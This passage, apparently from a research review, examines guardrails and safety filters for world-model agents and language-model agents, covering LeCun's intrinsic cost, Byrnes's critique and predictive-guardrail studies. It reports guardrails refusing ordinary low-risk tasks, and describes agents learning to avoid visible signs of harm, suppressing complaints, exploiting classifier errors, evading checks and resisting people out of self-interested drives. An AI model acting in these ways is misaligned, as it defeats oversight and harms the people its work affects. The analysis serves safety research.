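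The services were small and artificial, and the six models were not the strongest available. One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash, read back every result without being told to and nearly always recovered, so the failure is not inherent in language models. Reading back results works only when the agent can inspect them.

Changes that cause a visible error are much easier to handle. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested renamed fields, outdated examples and distracting extra tools. A repair layer that needed no retraining raised a small model's accuracy from 58 to 81 per cent on one benchmark, and an automatic validator could detect 65 of the 67 failures caused by the changes. But these changes left the meaning of each tool intact. If the meaning of priority 1 changed from "most urgent" to "least urgent", a validator would not detect it, because 1 is still a permitted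 value. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, finds that current systems mostly lack ways to detect such drift before it causes failures.

### Errors that appear late or never

An agent can check a calendar entry within seconds, but a shortage caused by a drug order might not appear for six weeks. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show that when each outcome arrives τ steps late, adaptive conformal inference behaves like τ copies taking turns, each of which learns only once every τ steps. The bound on the average miss rate grows by a factor of τ.

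With the settings above, the bound becomes 17τ/T. For an agent that places one order a day and learns each outcome after 42 days, the bound is 714/T, which takes 7,140 days, or almost 20 years, to fall to 10 percentage points. If each outcome arrived the next day, it would take 170 days. These figures are for the worst case. A larger step size would shorten the wait but make the threshold more erratic.

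How much a delay matters depends on how long old errors remain informative. El Halabi and Brandt measure this with the ratio r = τ/L, where τ is the delay and L is the time over which past errors lose most of their relevance. In the simplest process they simulated, the correlation between the latest known error and the one the agent needs to anticipate is e⁻ʳ. With a six-week delay, that correlation is only 0.05 if L is two weeks (r = 3) but 0.89 if L is a year, so an agent can keep up with slow changes even when feedback is late. For the other persistent processes they simulated, the ratio predicted overall performance less well.

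Some errors never show up in the system's data. A patient who got the wrong medicine may go to another hospital, and a customer may leave without complaining. If the guardrail blocks a plan, nobody learns whether the plan would have been harmful. A system that treats the absence of complaints as evidence of accurate prediction will reduce its safety margins without evidence to justify it.

### Changes that the agent causes

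Suppliers, customers and competitors also respond to what an agent does. Researchers call this performativity, meaning that a prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, drivers who follow a traffic forecast can jam the road it recommends.

Suppose an agent orders drugs for many hospitals. It predicts a shortage of size h and orders extra stock, which worsens the shortage to 1 + 1.5h. If it predicts 1, the shortage is 2.5. After retraining on that result, it predicts 2.5, and the shortage grows to 4.75. The shortage keeps growing with each further round of retraining.

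Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that such a loop can settle even when the feedback is strong. Part of the outcome has to be independent of the model, like the 1 in this example, and training has to penalize large predictions strongly enough. With a penalty of strength δ, each new prediction is (1 + 1.5h)/(1 + δ). If δ = 1, the predictions converge to 2.

This is a good answer to the fear that retraining must spiral out of control, but the agent's prediction is still too low. When it predicts 2, the actual shortage is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. A prediction that is always half the true value may still rank plans correctly, but a guardrail with a fixed limit would let through twice as much harm as its designers intended. Hardt also shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback from successive rounds of retraining, which would reveal the gap between the predicted and actual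 shortage. This method works if the feedback is constant, but not in general if it changes over time.

In practice, an agent's own effects mix with outside changes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) proves that retraining on the latest data can track this combination if the agent's influence is weak enough and the outside changes are mild. Retraining fails when the outside changes are unpredictable. The agent's data can also mislead it about its own influence. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which the people in a model's data fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

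### Can continual updates keep the model current?

Developers can keep training the world model as new observations arrive. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result. Its world model updates continually and, by construction, cannot forget earlier experience. A planner using it learned a series of new tasks without losing old skills, and did better than planners with deep world models. However, the method relies on a shallow model, and general agents will probably need deep ones to interpret images and text.

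Deep models recover more slowly. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained a simulated robot to walk and then doubled gravity. A detector that monitored the model's prediction error for a sudden rise flagged the change 200 to 1,000 frames later. The agent then discarded all but the latest 10,000 of its roughly 150,000 stored steps.

In runs where the robot discarded data at the moment of the change, its average score between 30,000 and 90,000 frames later was 459, compared with 256 for a robot that kept all its data. Before the change it had scored about 900. After a milder increase in gravity, the robot that kept all its data returned to about 900, while the one that discarded data reached only 716. An agent therefore has to judge how serious a change is before it has much evidence. If it adapts while in use, its mistakes affect real patients or customers, unlike those the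 walking robot made in a simulator.

Some robots adapt without retraining. Yang cites earlier work in which a legged robot inferred its load, wear and terrain from recent experience. A general agent trained on very varied conditions might do the same. That would shorten the dangerous period, but the agent would still need some observations that reveal the change.

A fixed safety rule doesn't remove this danger. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a series of tasks near a coffee mug, under an unchanging rule that it must not tip the mug over. With one training method, the arm succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts, but safety violations jumped when it switched to a new task, and again when that task came back later. With another method, the jumps disappeared, but the arm succeeded in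 only 14 per cent of attempts. A hard-wired guardrail would keep the rule, unlike these policies, which had to learn it from penalties, but it would still be applying it to predictions from a model that was in the middle of adapting.

Each update also requires recalibration. The limit on Cao and Bansal's radius is a distance in one model's latent space, and the same distance may mean something different after an update, especially if the update changes what a latent state means. The safety value and backup policy also come from training inside the old model. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) collects calibration data with the filter switched on, so that the data include its interventions. This partly solves the exchangeability problem, but developers would have to collect new data whenever they changed the model or the filter.

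Conformal calibration needs at least 19 cases to set a threshold for a 5 per cent error rate, and at least 999 for one error in 1,000. A robotics team can collect those in a simulator overnight. If developers update a drug-ordering agent every day and the outcomes of its orders take six weeks to appear, they will have updated it 42 times before the first calibration case for today's version is complete. They can use either a calibrated model that is at least six weeks old or a current one whose thresholds they set for an earlier version.

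## Can a fixed cost recognise harm in a learned representation?

Even a perfectly accurate world model would not make a guardrail reliable, because the guardrail must also recognise harm in the model's predictions. Suppose the robot arm grips the bag so hard that it crushes the sweets. The model may predict this exactly, but a guardrail that penalises only spills gives the plan a cost of zero.

This is a specification error, because the model predicts the right future but the cost does not count it as harm. In a prediction error, the model predicts the wrong future, though the cost would have counted the real one as harm. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two so that nobody mistakes a missing safety objective for an inaccurate model, or the reverse. The errors also need different repairs, since more data will not help a guardrail that has no term for crushed sweets, and adding that term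 will not help if the model predicts that the sweets stay whole.

After an accident, engineers can look for the cause by encoding images of the actual outcome and applying the guardrail cost to the resulting latent states. If the cost is now above zero, the prediction was wrong. If it is still zero, they can train a new classifier on the same latent states, with the harm labelled. If the classifier detects the crushed sweets, the cost lacked a term for them. If it can't, the encoder probably discarded the evidence, or the camera never recorded it, and changing the cost won't help.

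An immutable guardrail preserves every specification error until the designers replace it.

### The constraint is usually a trained classifier

Some of LeCun's examples of intrinsic cost are easy to write down, because a robot has sensors for joint force, heat and battery charge. Most harms have no such sensor. Latent safety filters therefore learn what failure looks like from labelled examples, as in the sweets experiment. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, train such a classifier ℓ by minimising

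average over safe examples of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failures of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

The sum is zero when every safe example scores at least δ and every failure scores −δ or less. With δ = 0.5, a safe image that scores 0.8 adds nothing, while a spill that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.3 adds 0.8 to the failure average. Training therefore tends to lower the spill's score, but it doesn't directly constrain the scores of situations that nobody labelled.

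A filter then treats the line ℓ(z) = 0 as a hard constraint, but the line's accuracy depends on the labels and the training. The labels also reflect judgements about what counts as failure. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a robot must not spill rice, but a spill counts as a failure only if more than five grains fall out. A robot that dropped four grains in each of ten pours would spill 40 grains, and none of the pours would count as a failure.

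Labels are easy to get in a simulator, which records every collision. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) trains its classifier on simulator labels and adds a training term that keeps the classifier's score smooth near the boundary.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the constraint while the robot is running. The user supplies an image of an unwanted outcome, such as chocolates lying in a certain part of a table, and the filter keeps the scene from becoming too similar to it. To allow this, the researchers trained the safety value and backup policy with randomly chosen images from the world model's data as the constraint. They used conformal calibration to set the similarity threshold.

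On a real robot arm sweeping objects across a table, the filter kept the objects far enough from the forbidden region in more than 98 per cent of recorded states. It also detected a region that lay between those covered by three specialised filters, all of which missed it. This removes one objection to fixed constraints, since a user can correct an omission without retraining anything.

The method still depends on a learned notion of similarity. In a simulated driving task, balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe states equally, was 76 per cent when the method compared the world model's raw latent states. It rose to 94 per cent after the researchers trained an extra network to make similarity reflect the car's position. That training required position labels, and the filter handles only the kinds of constraint image that the world model has already seen. A constraint such as not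 giving misleading financial advice would also be hard to express as an image.

### Dangers that the sensors do not show

A classifier with perfect labels can still fail if the latent state lacks the information the classifier needs. Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the system is in danger now. In a prediction gap, they show a failure once it has begun but lack the information the model needs to predict it.

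To create an estimation gap, the researchers had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72 °C, and an ordinary camera cannot measure temperature. They trained one filter on camera images alone and another on camera and infrared images. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the camera-only filter failed to lift it in 17 trials.

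A standard accuracy test would have given little warning. A simple classifier that read the encoded camera images labelled 87 per cent of moments correctly, compared with 97 per cent for infrared. But a classifier can score well by nearly always answering "safe" when most moments are safe. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated what share of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes:

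I(Y; X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y without the observation X, and I(Y; X) is how much X reduces it. The camera reduced the uncertainty by about 22 per cent and infrared by about 80 per cent.

In the rice task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be full or empty, and the camera shows rice only once it is falling out. The camera-only model therefore often fails to predict spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, it put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor in the robot's finger, the model made this mistake once.

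In a small simulation with a more worrying result, a vehicle starts on a hot surface and has to leave before it overheats, but it looks burnt on camera only after it has left. The filter with infrared drove the vehicle off the surface. The camera-only filter kept it there, because staying put avoided failure in that filter's latent space. The labels correctly reflected the true temperature, but the backup policy still learned to avoid visible signs of harm rather than the harm itself.

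A general agent could learn the same thing without intending to deceive. If a guardrail for a drug-ordering agent detects harm through complaints, a plan that makes complaining harder has a lower predicted cost than one that leaves the complaints line open. Designers can reduce this danger by choosing evidence that the agent cannot suppress, but they first have to notice that it can suppress complaints.

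### What better training and calibration can repair

The obvious remedy is to add sensors, which the robot may need only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received camera images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, the camera images still contained almost no information about the current temperature, so the filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, often too early. The model had apparently learned that lifting a pan cools it, which was enough to produce a good backup policy but not to time the intervention well.

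For the rice, the researchers did not change the model. They calibrated the filter's threshold on 50 spills, aiming to let at most 12 per cent of spills through. The camera-only filter then rejected any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2 per cent or more, while the filter with touch had a threshold of 24 per cent. Both filters allowed spills in 14 per cent of 50 new trials with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60 per cent of the pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18 per cent.

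Calibration can thus compensate for missing information, but the robot becomes much less useful.

### Safe and unsafe situations with the same latent state

In the rice task, the camera never recorded the decisive fact. An encoder can also discard a fact that the camera did record. Mootz and colleagues prove a result that covers both cases. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, any check that uses only that state and the proposed action must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. This applies to safety values, failure classifiers and guardrail costs, however carefully they are built. A second encoder that works from the original observation can recover what the first one discarded, but not what the sensors missed.

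Latent states are long lists of continuous numbers, so two recorded situations almost never match exactly. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define overlap as the share of safe transitions (each a situation, an action and its outcome) that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous transition.

Suppose 360 of 900 recorded safe transitions lie in cells that also contain a hazard, an overlap of 40 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell containing a hazard to refuse all the recorded hazards, so it also refuses at least 40 per cent of the safe transitions.

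The overlap depends heavily on the requirement that the filter miss no hazards. If 200 of those 360 safe transitions share a cell with a single hazard, a filter that accepts this cell misses one hazard but refuses only 160 of the 900, or 18 per cent. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. A real filter can use a trained classifier to separate transitions within a cell, so the overlap is useful for comparing latent states, but it does not set a limit for every possible filter.

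The researchers tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block is placed at random and appears only in the camera image. The first filter used the planner's own latent state. The second used a latent state from a world model also trained on safety labels. The third used a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, and left the world model unchanged. All three used a threshold calibrated to accept about 2 per cent of hazards.

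| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of all runs ended in contact with a wall and 11 per cent in contact with the block. The separate encoder cut these figures to 6 and 1 per cent. The other filters had slightly fewer wall contacts, partly because they often stopped the ball altogether.

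The planner's latent state retained almost no information about the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave the same result for both scenes in every pair. The separate encoder's filter distinguished the two scenes in 86 per cent of the pairs.

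The planner's filter met its calibrated guarantee throughout, accepting fewer than 2 per cent of all hazards, but it accepted more than 15 per cent of those caused by the block. A low overall acceptance rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for the hazards that the encoder has dropped.

These results come from one maze and one world model, and Mootz and colleagues tested only one training run of each of the two weaker encoders. Safety labels helped more in *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, which trained 60 encoders for a cart on a track. It measured how far safety can vary among situations that share a latent state. Training the encoder to also predict safety reduced this variation more than tenfold without worsening control of the cart. The world model's prediction error did not indicate which encoders had high variation.

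The maze result is directly relevant to LeCun's proposal because the world model came from a paper he co-authored, *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026). A model that only has to predict its own next latent state can discard information that control requires. The paper therefore also trains the model to reconstruct the whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. The maze model was trained this way and still lost information about the block, probably because the ball's motion is enough to infer the pushes.

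A designer could give the guardrail its own encoder, but would then need a second model to predict that encoder's latent states over the whole plan. A guardrail cost has to score states many steps ahead, and no camera images of those states exist yet. The second model would also make prediction errors of its own. A filter would not need this model because it can work from the current camera image and one proposed action.

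### Byrnes's critique of the intrinsic cost

In the cases so far, the designers at least knew which harm they wanted to prevent. Byrnes, who works full-time on designing motivations for AI systems of this kind, gives a two-part argument that nobody can yet write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent controllable or kind.

The drives that LeCun lists can give an agent reasons to resist people. An agent that wants to avoid an empty battery has a reason to stop people from withholding power, and a curious agent has a reason to resist people who give it dull work. Byrnes doubts that designers can simply delete these drives, because curiosity may be essential to learning and because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to seek resources and control.

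The other part concerns the social drives that are supposed to counteract this. LeCun's paper mentions them in a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate whether nearby humans are happy, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers then freeze the trained network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

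Byrnes expects this to fail in two places. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. In both cases, the agent's search would tend to find the mistakes. He gives the example of an agent that keeps people strapped to beds on a heroin drip while they thank it. The network would give this an excellent score because the people would look happy and grateful.

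The second part is the stronger one for guardrails. The harmful drives belong to the wider 2022 architecture, and a guardrail that only penalises a few outcomes does not need curiosity or hunger. But any guardrail that relies on a classifier can misjudge the unfamiliar situations that search finds, and this problem already occurs with reward models. How bad it would be in a general agent is still a matter of judgement, and Byrnes offers examples but no measurements.

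One commenter objected that the cost module would use latent states, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the network generalise but thought it would make labelling harder. A latent state may contain information about how the agent interprets a scene, which people cannot easily rate. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on which aspect the latent state represents.

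Another suggested that a better target would be to predict how people today would judge a future if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. This would deal with the heroin example, since hardly anyone would choose that future in advance. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's sketch is easy to improve on, but said nobody has a version good enough to give strong grounds for confidence.

A third commenter noted that GPT-4 already seemed able to reason about morality in line with human values. Models have improved much since then, and they could supply far more labels than a team of people watching videos. This weakens the claim that designers cannot describe harm at all. But a cost built from a language model's judgements would still be a trained classifier, which could be exploited in the same way.

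### When the meaning of the latent state changes

Byrnes also asked in the comments how an immutable cost could work if the latent states it uses keep changing as the world model learns. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, where the first encodes the height of the bag and the second encodes the quantity of sweets on the table. The guardrail cost is the amount by which the second number exceeds 0.1.

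A clean, high lift has the latent state (0.8, 0) and costs nothing. A spill near the table has the latent state (0.1, 0.6) and costs 0.5. Further training happens to swap the two numbers. The clean lift becomes (0, 0.8) and costs 0.7, while the spill becomes (0.6, 0.1) and costs nothing. The model predicts as well as before, but the unchanged guardrail now penalises height and ignores spills.

Real latent states have hundreds of numbers and change in more complicated ways, but the effect occurs in practice. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) studied probes, simple classifiers that extract a particular fact from a language model's internal activations. After the language model trained for another 1,500 steps, the probes' accuracy fell almost to chance.

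The activations still encoded the facts, but in a different arrangement. Dingeto compared activations from before and after the extra training and calculated a linear transformation with a shift that converted one set into the other. This restored the probes in all nine cases without labels. Designers could put such a converter between an updated world model and an old guardrail. But the converter would be learned and would change with each update, so the immutable cost would depend on a mutable part. A converter fitted to everyday situations might also convert activations from rare hazards incorrectly.

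Without a converter, the failure may be hard to notice. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) added small disturbances to the inputs of safety classifiers for language models. A shift of about one degree lowered the classifiers' score from 85 per cent to 50 per cent, or chance, but their average confidence fell by only 14 per cent. They gave 72 per cent of their wrong answers with high confidence. The disturbances were artificial, so the experiment does not show how often real updates do this much damage.

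A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed that the world model's high-level concepts could change as slowly as its "immutable" components, which the commenter described as learning very slowly, when engineers release a new version. The commenter suggested that these concepts might have to stay nearly the same for at least five years so that people could keep up. This would protect the guardrail, but the model would be out of date wherever new concepts were needed sooner.

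A less drastic choice is to freeze only the encoder and keep training the part that predicts how latent states change. DINO-WM does this with its image encoder. Each latent state then keeps its meaning while the agent learns about slippery roads or stiffer bags. But the encoder cannot learn to represent a hazard it currently discards.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the model with extra outputs that must report chosen facts, so that those facts stay readable. On a language model with 160 million parameters, new probes scored between 0.95 and 1.00 at finding the chosen facts, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training, where 0.5 is chance. The model's ordinary predictions got only slightly worse when Dingeto balanced the training well. To use this method for a guardrail, developers would have to name the relevant hazards before training the world model.

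### Is an explicit world model easier to inspect?

Despite these problems, LeCun's design has an advantage. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post on the same forum, argues that an agent with a separate world model, cost and planner is easier to understand than one that maps observations straight to actions. The agent chooses a plan because the future it predicts from that plan has a low cost. Engineers can therefore look at the predicted future before the agent acts and reject the plan if that future contains something terrible.

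If an agent with a world model plans to crush the sweets, its prediction may show them being crushed even though the guardrail has no term for that, and a person who sees the prediction can object. This is a benefit over an agent without a world model, which gives people no prediction to inspect.

But the prediction consists of latent states that somebody has to interpret. The post expresses optimism that researchers can learn to do this. Byrnes replied that it looks extremely hard, though even harder in other designs. Another commenter doubted that anyone could reliably locate humans in a world model whose contents keep shifting. According to the post, the world model may begin to influence decisions in ways its name does not suggest if the parts train together, and a powerful agent could learn to evade the checks.

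A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested using a separate network to translate latent states into ordinary language. Dingeto tested a released network that does this for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its descriptions were enough to reconstruct the activations with a score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Dingeto reversed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions one at a time, the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of them.

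The test was not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, a description can capture the general topic and get the details wrong, and safety often depends on a detail. "The arm lifts a bag of sweets" accurately describes both a clean lift and a spill. Probes for facts that the designers chose in advance are more trustworthy, but they will not reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for.

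### What would harm look like for a general agent?

A robot's failure set contains states such as "sweets on the table". For many other tasks, the final state is not enough to determine whether the agent did harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example. A certain disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

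Suppose 80 out of 100 patients would survive under either of two treatments. Treatment 1 cures 60 patients, and of the other 40, 20 recover on their own and 20 die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80 patients and the other 20 die, but 10 of those 20 would have lived without treatment. A guardrail that counts deaths assigns both treatments the same cost, although most doctors would strongly prefer treatment 1 because it kills nobody.

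Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U measures how well off the person is, and the expectation averages over what might have happened to that same person under the default. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

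A world model seems well suited to recognising harm because it can simulate both the default action and the proposed one. It has to predict what would happen to the same patient in each case, because both treatments raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent and comparing averages is not enough. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for one patient, so outcome data alone cannot confirm that the model's predictions are right. The designers also have to choose the default, which might be no treatment, a placebo or normal medical practice.

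Money raises the same difficulty. Suppose an agent invests a client's £10,000 and the balance falls to £8,000. That same £8,000 could be the result of a risk the client knowingly took, the result of the agent ignoring the client's instructions, or a better outcome than keeping the client's old investments, which would have been worth £7,000.

Much of the harm from advice lies in what the other person comes to believe. An agent may give a customer accurate facts that leave a false impression, and the conversation may look the same whether or not the customer has understood, which is an estimation gap. There is also a prediction gap, because the loss may appear only years later, when the customer makes a claim on an unsuitable insurance policy.

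In institutions, harm often depends on procedure. Two public contracts may go to the same supplier at the same price, one after a fair competition and the other after officials rigged it. A cost over states can express such harms if designers include the history of the competition in the state. But the world model must then preserve the relevant history, and training does little to ensure this if the history makes no difference to the model's next predictions. The designers must also know which parts of the history matter and find people who agree on the labels.

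General agents have one advantage over robots. A camera image has to pass through an encoder before anything can judge it, but a payment is already an exact number. Designers can require a person's approval for any payment above £1,000 and check the payment directly, without a classifier or latent state. Such a rule works well for the harm it covers, but it does not stop an agent from making 20 payments of £950 unless the designers also limit the total. It also can't check whether the client understood the risk, because the accounts don't record that.

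## Do predictive guardrails make language-model agents safer?

The closest test of a guardrail cost outside robotics comes from language-model agents that operate computers or do chores in simulated households. Before the agent acts, a language model forecasts the action's consequences, and the system uses the forecast to warn the agent or block the action. Researchers call this a predictive guardrail. A reactive guardrail judges only whether the action looks harmful now. Several teams published predictive systems in 2026 and mostly reported large safety gains. A November 2026 study examined where those gains come from and found that the forecasts often help less than expected.

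### How SafePred checks an action

In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that gets a Python project running by changing the computer's own version of Python. This breaks other software that depends on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. They built SafePred to catch this kind of delayed harm.

1. **Collect the rules.** A language model turns written safety policies into a structured list, merges duplicates and adds a general rule against drifting from the user's goal.
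2. **Propose.** The agent looks at the screen and proposes an action.
3. **Forecast.** Another language model, acting as the world model, receives the screen's contents, the action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and its last few steps. It describes in words how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It does not simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable.
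4. **Score.** The world model lists the rules that the action would break, and a formula converts the list into a risk score.
5. **Decide.** If the score is below a threshold (0.7 in the published examples), the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and returns to step 2, up to a maximum number of attempts.

In one run, the agent had to test a script that needed the user's password. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt and gave the action a risk score of 0.8. After the refusal, the agent stopped and waited for the user to enter the real password.

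With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised compliance with the rules from 87 to 99 per cent and task success from 22 to 35 per cent on OS-Harm, a benchmark of office and programming tasks. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 55 to 98 per cent and task success from 63 to 98 per cent.

It is less clear how much of this comes from looking ahead. A reactive guardrail built on the same language model reached 93 per cent compliance on both benchmarks. A general safety prompt reached 95 per cent on OS-Harm, though task success fell to 16 per cent. There was also little delayed harm to prevent. Without a guardrail, the agent broke a rule in only 3 of the 44 tasks the researchers had selected for long-term risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

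### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used SafePred-style forecasts and varied how much they influenced the agent. In the first setting, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, the system used forecasts to check proposed actions, blocked those it rated too risky and checked each revision again.

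Each of four language models served as the agent in two environments and normally made its own forecasts. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows with limits on which tools, files and information the agent may use, and its safety adherence score falls with each violation. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, and the table gives the share of these tasks that the agent completed with safety confirmed. Each cell shows the results with no forecast, with advice and with the gate.

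| Agent | Digital: safety adherence | Digital: task completion | Household: completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

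On the digital workflows, the gate raised safety adherence for all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but it lowered task completion for GLM and GPT. Advice helped two agents slightly and made two slightly worse.

Some of these differences are probably noise. Zhao and colleagues report three baselines for Qwen without forecasts, one for each predictor they paired it with, and its safety adherence ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is therefore weak evidence, but the gains for Qwen and GLM are much too large to dismiss as noise.

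The household results are noisier still. GPT safely completed 5.5 percentage points fewer tasks when advice was available, although it never used the forecasting tool. The forecasts therefore cannot have caused the drop, which came from either chance or the presence of an extra tool. Compared with a drop of that size, only Gemini's 12.6-point gain under the gate clearly stands out, and perhaps GLM's 7.1-point loss.

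SafePred improved task success, while this gate sometimes reduced completion, probably because the tasks differ. In WASP, an attack diverts the agent from its task, so blocking the attack also helps the agent finish. In HarnessAudit, the forbidden file or tool is often a convenient way to do the work, so blocking it can make the task harder to finish.

The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as running without a forecast on the digital workflows (850,000 instead of 135,000) and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Every check sends the history and the rules to the predictor again, and every refusal makes the agent replan.

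### Better results on phones and with restricted tools

Other guardrails have done better on safety or cost. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate phones. The guardrail screens the user's request, then predicts in words what the next screen will show after each proposed action and labels the action safe or unsafe. The paper reports weighted scores that combine dangerous and needlessly cautious behaviour, but the separate rates can be worked out from them. Three agents completed 37 to 46 per cent of the high-risk tasks without the guardrail and 13 to 16 per cent with it. With the guardrail, they also refused 17 to 26 per cent of the low-risk tasks, which they had almost never refused before.

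*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts earlier in the process. Its guardrail predicts the state that an action will lead to and hides any tools that would be dangerous there. For example, an agent that gains administrator access might be able to open a particular port but not switch off the firewall. On ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tools, the guardrail raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its usefulness score only from 0.25 to 0.22. However, it had trained on ToolEmu's tools. On an unfamiliar benchmark, it still raised the safety score from 31 to 78 per cent, but left many more failures than on ToolEmu.

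SafeMCP also cut the total cost of the ToolEmu test by 38 per cent, because the guardrail was a small model and the agent made 382 calls instead of 584. The sixfold token use in the November study therefore came from using the full acting model as the predictor, and is not inherent to forecasting.

### Missed risks and longer forecasts

Zhao and colleagues tested how well seven language models forecast risk by giving them recordings of earlier runs, each cut off at some point. The models had to identify whether the next action was risky and predict whether later ones would be, up to six actions ahead in the digital workflows and three in the household.

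Overall accuracy was often fairly high even when a model missed many of the risky actions, which can happen because most actions are harmless. Several models also detected noticeably fewer risks beyond the first action, while their accuracy barely changed. Not every model showed this decline, and Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained to simulate the environments that agents work in, continued to detect risks comparatively well.

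The test is harder than a planner's prediction task because a planner chooses the whole sequence of actions and has to predict only how the world will respond. These models received one proposed action and also had to predict what the agent would do afterwards, so some of the decline reflects uncertainty about the agent.

Yu and colleagues tested their model on 204 recordings of phone use, half of them unsafe. It missed 21 of the 102 unsafe recordings and raised false alarms on about 41 of the 102 safe ones. The model's input was the whole recording, so its errors were failures to recognise harm rather than to predict it.

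They also tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned only to predict the next screen. It predicted screens slightly more accurately than the model it was built from (71 per cent compared with 70), but caught fewer of the unsafe recordings (51 per cent compared with 64). As with the robot world models, predicting more accurately did not necessarily make a model better at judging safety.

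In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how protection weakens when a guardrail has to predict further ahead. Their guardrail reads the run so far, writes a summary of what is likely to happen next, and then classifies the run as safe or unsafe. They limited how much of each run the guardrail received. The average rate of successful attacks or unsafe outcomes across three benchmarks was as follows:

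| Share of the run visible | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| 25% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 17.5% |
| 75% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 7.2% |

The effect was strongest on a benchmark of long computer tasks, in which evidence of danger often appears late. Unsafe outcomes rose from 7.5 per cent with everything visible to 49.8 per cent with a quarter visible.

### Does the content of the forecast matter?

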